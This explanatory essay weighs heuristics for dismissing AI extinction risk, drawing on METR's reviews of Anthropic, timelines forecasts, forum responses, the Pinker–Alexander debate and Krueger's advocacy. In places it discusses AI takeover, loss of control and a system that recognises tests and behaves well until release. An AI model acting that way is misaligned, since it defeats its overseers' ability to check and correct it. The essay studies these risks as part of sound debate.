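*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an outside assessment by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment low as of July 2026. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, rather than to the success of safeguards or alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly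 brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. If limited ability is what keeps the risk low, the risk has to be reassessed for every more capable model.

### No grounding in personal experience

The sceptic trains AI systems, finds them "dumb as doorknobs", and cannot believe that they will outsmart their makers in a few years. This heuristic deserves respect because people who work with a technology every day see failures that never reach the headlines, and there were plenty in 2019. OpenAI's GPT-2, the most talked-about language model of that year, could write a few fluent paragraphs but soon became incoherent.

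That experience is out of date. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a benchmark called MirrorCode, in which agents must recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take humans weeks. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. By the autumn the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

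The deeper problem with the rule is that experience only covers systems that already exist. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the best within a year. A professional who relied on experience at the start of that year would have judged every existing program correctly but been wrong about what came next. Progress elsewhere may be less abrupt, since Go has fixed rules and a program can easily play itself millions of times, but the example shows that experience may give little warning.

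The sceptic also finds it absurd that a system could outwit someone who controls "the very substrate of their existence". The owner of the computers can switch them off, provided they know something is wrong. One of the four break-ins that Anthropic reported happened in January 2026, and the company did not find the transcripts until August.

Good experiences are weak evidence about later systems for the same reason. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Supervision is easier while people can still judge a system's work, and they may not always be able to. Good behaviour should still ease the worry, though a sceptic could fairly complain that this reasoning lets people dismiss it. How much good behaviour should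 reassure anyone depends on whether it continues in systems that people can no longer easily check.

Greater ability in AI systems does not by itself show that they would take over. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, breaks the usual argument into three further claims: superhuman systems will tend to pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad by human standards, and systems with bad goals will probably make the future bad. She finds gaps in all three. She also objects that the argument seems to prove too much, because it would apply to corporations. They can do things no individual can and they pursue goals that differ from humanity's, yet they haven't taken over the world. A defender can reply that corporations are made of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or resign. Bensinger and colleagues accept the claims that Grace doubts and conclude that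 superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would be expected to cause human extinction. The two sides could disagree about these claims even if they agreed about every benchmark result.

### Too far off

The sceptic's final complaint is that the future is too hard to predict, so we should wait until we can "envision more specific issues, scenarios, and threats". Andrew Ng made a famous version of this argument in 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. This heuristic is a sensible way to set priorities, because work on a distant problem often rests on assumptions that turn out to be wrong.

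But it confuses the claim that the danger is distant with the claim that nobody can do anything useful about it yet. An asteroid due to hit the Earth in fifty years is distant, but the best time to deflect it is now, while a small push is enough.

The boldest recent forecast of how far away advanced AI is comes from Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which roughly means that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much, although they think the industry urgently ought to do so.

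Their methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028. The biggest influence was METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. This could mean that things are moving very fast, that the model isn't very good, or both.

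The group's dates have also moved a good deal. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little change. The group deserves credit for publishing each revision, but its changing forecasts are a reason not to take any particular year too seriously.

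METR is cautious about its own findings, and would not be surprised if the true rate of progress at Anthropic were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 forecast slower progress, giving a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. Many people now consider that forecast slow, but even 2047 falls within the careers of the students Krueger was arguing with.

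These are dates for abilities that a takeover would probably require, not for takeover itself. Grace's doubts about goals and control apply no matter when AI gains those abilities.

The claim that nothing useful can be done yet was more reasonable in 2019, but it was already doubtful. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind had trained AI systems by asking people which of two behaviours they preferred. Developers later used this technique to make chatbots follow instructions. The example is mixed because the technique also helped turn language models into profitable products, and it works less well when people cannot tell which behaviour is better. Much of the more theoretical safety work from those years has had no comparable use so far. The sceptic was right that it was hard to know which work would matter, but that is a reason to try several approaches rather than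 wait.

Waiting for a problem to become specific is safe only if it can then be solved before it becomes dangerous. There are now many specific problems. If Lifland and colleagues are right, there may be about a year to work on them before AI takes over most of the research. Cotra complains that the field has not yet settled how to measure the risk.

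## How readers received the post, and whether the heuristics survive the arguments

Readers mostly argued about how Krueger had worded the heuristics and how much weight someone who has already studied the case for AI x-risk should give them.

### Complaints about the wording

A contributor called Flo summarized the post in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research edited by Rohin Shah. Flo recalled once being critical of AI risk for similar reasons, and concluded that advocates should frame their pitch so that it does not trigger these heuristics. Flo still welcomed criticism, but thought it much more helpful when critics had engaged with the arguments.

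The advice works better for some entries than for others. An advocate who begins by naming worried computer scientists corrects a sceptic's factual mistake, but avoiding the word "extinction" because it sounds extreme only postpones the objection.

Someone copied Krueger's list to the Effective Altruism Forum, where it offended a commenter who claimed to be one of the more senior researchers on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly everything people can). The commenter called some of the entries "intentional strawmen", such as one that assumes no insiders are worried, when Krueger knew that some were. In the commenter's view, a post about good heuristics should have made the arguments good, and this one mostly made the commenter less willing to take part in such discussions.

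One reply agreed, saying that some of the heuristics reflect real difficulties in finding the truth, while others are irrelevant or come from a misunderstanding. It said the list implied that all eight were of the second kind, which came close to mocking the people who hold them. The researcher answered that the mockery was the problem. Safety researchers could feel justified because the arguments look bad, and sceptics could feel justified because they can think of better versions, so neither side would want to talk further. The person who had copied the list also disliked the word "good" in the title, but thought that even the crude versions capture what many people believe and are easier to remember.

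Krueger had a partial defence. He had said he was writing from the perspective of someone with very little exposure to the ideas, and an accurate account of that person's views would include their mistakes. But he was also arguing that such a person might be right not to listen. To support that argument, he needed the strongest version of each heuristic, and he did not give it in the entries about outsiders and Hollywood.

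Another reader, commenting on *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, worried that people would believe the entries. The reader quoted psychological research on the "continued influence effect", in which people keep relying on information after it has been retracted, even when they remember the retraction well. Warning people about the effect in detail beforehand weakened it more than a vaguer reminder that nobody checks every fact. Adding a plausible alternative explanation to the detailed warning weakened it further, but nothing eliminated the effect. The reader also cited a finding that misleading headlines distort what people remember of an article and infer from it.

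The reader therefore proposed changing the title to say that the heuristics only "suggest" the case is weak, starting entries with phrases like "Some people may believe", and moving Krueger's closing caveat above the list. The caveat directly corrects only the entry about experts, so it would give readers at most a general warning about the rest. The reader also suggested adding a correction under each of the most disputable entries, which is closer to what worked best in the experiments. The reader expected little harm anyway with such a well-informed audience, and thought that several of the heuristics should make people somewhat less concerned.

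Krueger had already noticed part of the problem. In an earlier comment under the list, he wrote that he should rephrase the entries to have "the type signature of 'heuristic'", meaning that they should be rules. Several of them, such as the one about non-experts, are factual claims. Rephrasing them would also have answered much of the strawman complaint, because Krueger could have endorsed the rules without pretending to believe the claims.

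Krueger also asked for a better reference for his statement that experts had voiced concern. One reader offered the Asilomar principles, a set of AI guidelines signed by many prominent researchers, but admitted that they were too weakly worded to count as a warning. Another reader, who had helped compile a list of worried researchers in 2016, now preferred explaining what each expert believes and why to listing names. This reader would also include the reasons of equally prominent sceptics and let people judge who reasons better. That would be more informative than counting names, but it takes the effort that heuristics are meant to save.

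Krueger had invited additions, and readers proposed two. One was that worrying about AI x-risk is weird. People can express only so many weird views before others stop taking them seriously, and most don't want this to be one of them. The other was that the concern makes AI researchers the villains. Someone whose income, status and sense of purpose come from AI research has a strong motive to reject the claim that the research endangers everyone. A reader objected that this didn't belong on a list of good heuristics. The objection is right, because the motive explains why researchers might dismiss the case without giving them any reason to. Weirdness may be a reason to avoid raising the concern in public, but it doesn't show that the concern is mistaken.

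### Deciding whether to look, and how much to believe

Shah added an opinion of his own to the newsletter's summary. Even after learning the arguments, he found six of the heuristics "quite compelling":

- People who predict doom from technology have usually been wrong.
- There is no concrete threat model.
- The claim is not empirically testable.
- It is too extreme.
- It is not well grounded in his experience with existing AI systems.
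- The danger is too far off for useful work now.

He wrote that all six made him "distinctly more skeptical of AI risk". He left out the two about outsiders and science fiction, which depend most directly on a mistake about who raised the concern.

Shah continued to work on AI safety. *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an issue of the same newsletter, summarises a conversation in which he was optimistic mainly because he expected people to see problems in advance and solve them, since nobody wants to build unaligned AI. In the discussion that followed, he said that his time was limited, so he had to concentrate on scenarios that he had some positive reason to think likely. He argued that being unable to rule out a sudden leap in AI's abilities was not enough, because we also can't rule out that we live in a simulation whose operators will shut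 it down unless we build a tower to the moon.

He also thought that if the long-term concerns were real, better evidence would appear and people would take it seriously. A critic replied that the people ignoring the existing evidence would ignore the new evidence too. The critic added that researchers normally test a design by running it, which stops being safe once a system can recognise a test and behave well until its release.

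Krueger discussed using the heuristics to screen arguments, but Shah had already studied the case and was using them to decide how much to believe. In a later LessWrong discussion about dismissing AI x-risk as ridiculous, one commenter accepted such heuristics for a first judgement of a field, but said that people who have engaged with the arguments should either find a specific disagreement or start to think the advocates may be right. Another participant mostly agreed. The heuristics are useful before someone examines the arguments, but much less informative afterward.

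The word "mostly" matters because people can read a bad argument carefully and still miss the flaw. A participant in the same discussion cited Marxist arguments that capitalism would collapse, which were probably strong and intuitive but turned out wrong. Under one pessimistic theory of AI progress, this person would have put the risk at about 99%, but lowered it to about 60% because theories can fail in unexpected ways, so the heuristic changed the estimate substantially without settling the question.

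The invented filter from earlier shows how the two uses work together. Of the 952 alarms that failed the researcher's heuristics, 2 were sound and 950 were not, so the odds that any one of them was sound were 1 to 475. Suppose the researcher reads one anyway and finds a strong argument, of a kind that appears in half of all sound alarms but only one in a hundred unsound ones. Such an argument is 50 times as likely to appear in a sound alarm as in an unsound one, so finding it multiplies the odds by 50.

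| | Sound | Unsound | Chance of being sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Alarms that fail the heuristics | 2 | 950 | 0.2% |
| Those that also have a strong argument | 1 | 9.5 | 9.5% |

The heuristics still count after someone has read the argument. Among all alarms with an argument this strong, 5 would be sound and 10 unsound, so the chance that one is sound is one in three. Among those that fail the heuristics, the chance is only 9.5%, so Shah was entitled to be more sceptical because of them. But a 9.5% chance of a real danger to humanity is far too large to ignore, even though rejecting the alarm without reading the argument was a sensible policy.

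The result depends heavily on how well the researcher can judge arguments. If one unsound alarm in ten comes with an argument that looks this strong, the argument multiplies the odds by only 5, and the answer is about 1%. Two people can therefore find the same steps plausible and reach very different conclusions, because one is more confident in their ability to spot a mistake.

People can also easily count the heuristics twice. In the example, failing them lowers the odds by a factor of 4.75, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 475. A researcher who reads the strong argument, arrives at 9.5%, and then thinks "but it still sounds like science fiction" may apply the same penalty again, despite having learned nothing new, and end up at about 2%.

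Treating the eight failures as independent is a bigger mistake. Suppose someone would give the claim even odds on the arguments alone, and thinks each failure should halve the odds. Eight independent failures would divide the odds by 256, leaving a chance of about 0.4%. But the heuristics overlap, and not only the ones about testing and experience. Being extreme is closely related to resembling past prophecies of doom, and coming from outsiders is closely related to coming from Hollywood. If the eight amount to three independent considerations, they divide the odds by 8, and the chance is about 11%. Nobody knows how many independent considerations there are, but a sceptic who feels that failing eight tests makes a claim nearly impossible has probably treated the tests as independent.

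### Pinker and Alexander

The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker is long past the screening stage, having expressed scepticism about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and argued about it ever since. On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and offered four written arguments instead. Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, and Pinker responded at much greater length on 23 November.

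Some of Pinker's arguments take the outside view. He calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximizer, which is Krueger's entry about extreme predictions together with the jab about paperclips. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him complaining that people who worry about AI share "a bad epistemic habit" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, that of starting from a couple of assumptions and adding "one dubious assumption after another". This is a fair warning about long chains of reasoning, but Pinker would still have to say which assumption is dubious and why.

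Alexander also accused Pinker of spreading personal attacks, such as the suggestion that people fear AI because they are male or live unconventional lives. Pinker denied attacking anyone personally and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Such remarks, whoever makes them, are a cruder form of the heuristic of judging a warning by who gives it, and they are of no use to someone who can examine the argument itself.

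Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with the ending of *AI 2027* in which AI exterminates humanity. He notes that the authors' most likely year when they published was 2027, which was only about six weeks away when he wrote, but acknowledges that their median dates were later. He implicitly compares them to doomsday prophets whose date is about to pass. But the extinction in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030. Also, when a forecast is spread over many years, even the most likely year can have a fairly low probability, so an uneventful 2027 would be evidence against the forecast but wouldn't refute it.

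Pinker also distrusts Alexander's estimate that the chance of AI wiping out humanity is between one in five and one in three. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard, quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points". Nobody can calculate this probability the way an insurer calculates the risk of fire, but calling the risk "preposterous" is also an estimate. Even if Alexander's figure were five times too high, the chance would still be at least 4%. To dismiss the risk, Pinker needs a reason to think the figure is hundreds of times too high.

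Pinker's better objections concern the argument itself. The first of the four in his September letter is that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a quantity of power that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

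Alexander replied that he needs only a common-sense notion of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point models will exceed humans. Progress will level off eventually, but he sees no compelling reason for it to do so just below human ability. He cited research that found a general factor of ability in rats and other animals, meaning that individuals or species that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. AI models show a similar pattern across generations, since the models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without specific training in those skills.

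He also criticized Pinker's forecasting record. In 2022 the two had argued over language models that could not add one trophy to two, and Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures. GPT-4 did the sum easily, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would "improve exponentially". This argument also takes an outside view, using past predictions that AI was about to stall as its reference class. It is a reason to distrust Pinker's forecasts of AI's capabilities.

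It is a weaker answer to his point about experiments. Navier–Stokes is a problem in pure mathematics, which a machine can solve without observing or experimenting on the world, but designing a weapon or running an economy requires facts that nobody can deduce. Alexander could fairly reply that a takeover would require only a large enough advantage over people, and that people have already written down a great deal of what a machine would need to know. The disagreement would then be about how much the need to run experiments would slow a very capable system, which researchers can study.

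Pinker's other main objection is about motives. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a 2022 Alignment Forum discussion, quotes him mocking the idea that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers there, some of them admirers of his books, complained that he seemed not to know about instrumental convergence, which does not depend on a machine having any such desire. Their reply defeats the objection as he phrased it, but a better version is Grace's doubt about whether capable systems will pursue goals persistently enough for the argument to apply. The relation between intelligence and a desire for power came up again when Pinker appeared on Michael Shermer's podcast, in the episode *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (2026).

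Robbins thinks the two men agree that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it, and that they differ only about the nature of AI. That may be too simple, given the size of Alexander's estimate. But it suggests that someone can reject most of the case for expecting an AI takeover and still want much of the same policy.

### Krueger's later position

Krueger became less forgiving of his colleagues. In 2019 he had allowed that they might be right not to spend time on the case. In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, his New Scientist comment article *Why do some AI researchers dismiss the potential risks to humanity?* (Krueger, 2023) argued that the main reasons for their lack of concern were "cultural and historical". After several rounds of hype had come to nothing, Krueger wrote, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they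 succeeded in replicating human intelligence, and had turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers were too quick to dismiss them as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. Shah had found both of these heuristics unconvincing.

The printed article, *Facing AI extinction*, also argues that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them phenomenally rich and powerful, even if it had a 1% chance of escaping their control and killing everyone. Krueger had used the 1% figure in 2019 to illustrate a non-trivial risk. Here he uses it to explain why a danger of that size might not stop anyone, since the person taking the gamble would get most of the benefit and everyone would share the risk.

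Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had entered the field hoping to find that experts had good reasons not to be concerned, but found that nobody was really thinking about it. He said that human extinction was a taboo topic for most of his career, and that researchers feared for their jobs if they raised it. If so, the heuristic about experts was less reliable than it looked, because it works only when experts say what they think. If a third of them were worried and only one in ten of those said so, an outsider would hear concern from about 3% of experts. Krueger is a campaigner describing his own past, so his account needs corroboration, but the anonymous surveys did find more concern than the field's public reputation suggested.

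Krueger says he also initiated the 2023 statement on extinction that Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of other researchers signed. He then founded Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to organise the public against the race to build superintelligence, and wrote *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (Krueger, 2026) as its chief executive. In September 2026 he welcomed calls from the heads of leading AI companies to slow down, but told Vennavally-Rao (2026), for *Human extinction 'just a matter of time'*, that the calls did not go far enough. He wanted "an immediate, indefinite international moratorium on frontier AI development".

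His argument for stopping relies on uncertainty. Krueger's *AI is not inevitable* (2025), which announced the nonprofit, argues that the risk of people losing control of superhuman AI is big and not worth taking if there is any "non-horrible" way to avoid it, though it does not say this loss of control is certain. It proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. The sceptic on his list had used uncertainty to argue for waiting, on the grounds that nobody can anticipate the problems of future systems. Krueger thinks it unreasonable to gamble everyone's life on progress stalling.

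Uncertainty alone cannot justify a moratorium, because people are uncertain about every new technology and should not ban them all. The risk must also be well above the level of a Pascal's mugging, and the losses from stopping must be bearable. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% might accept a moratorium that meant giving up a great deal, while someone who puts it at one in a million would not give up even a modest medical advance.

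A demand to dismantle the world's most advanced chip factories is also likely to trigger the heuristic about extreme claims. Still, Krueger seems to have partly taken Flo's advice. He tells potential supporters of Evitable that they don't have to believe superintelligence could cause extinction, or even that it is real, as long as they think humanity should not be building it now.
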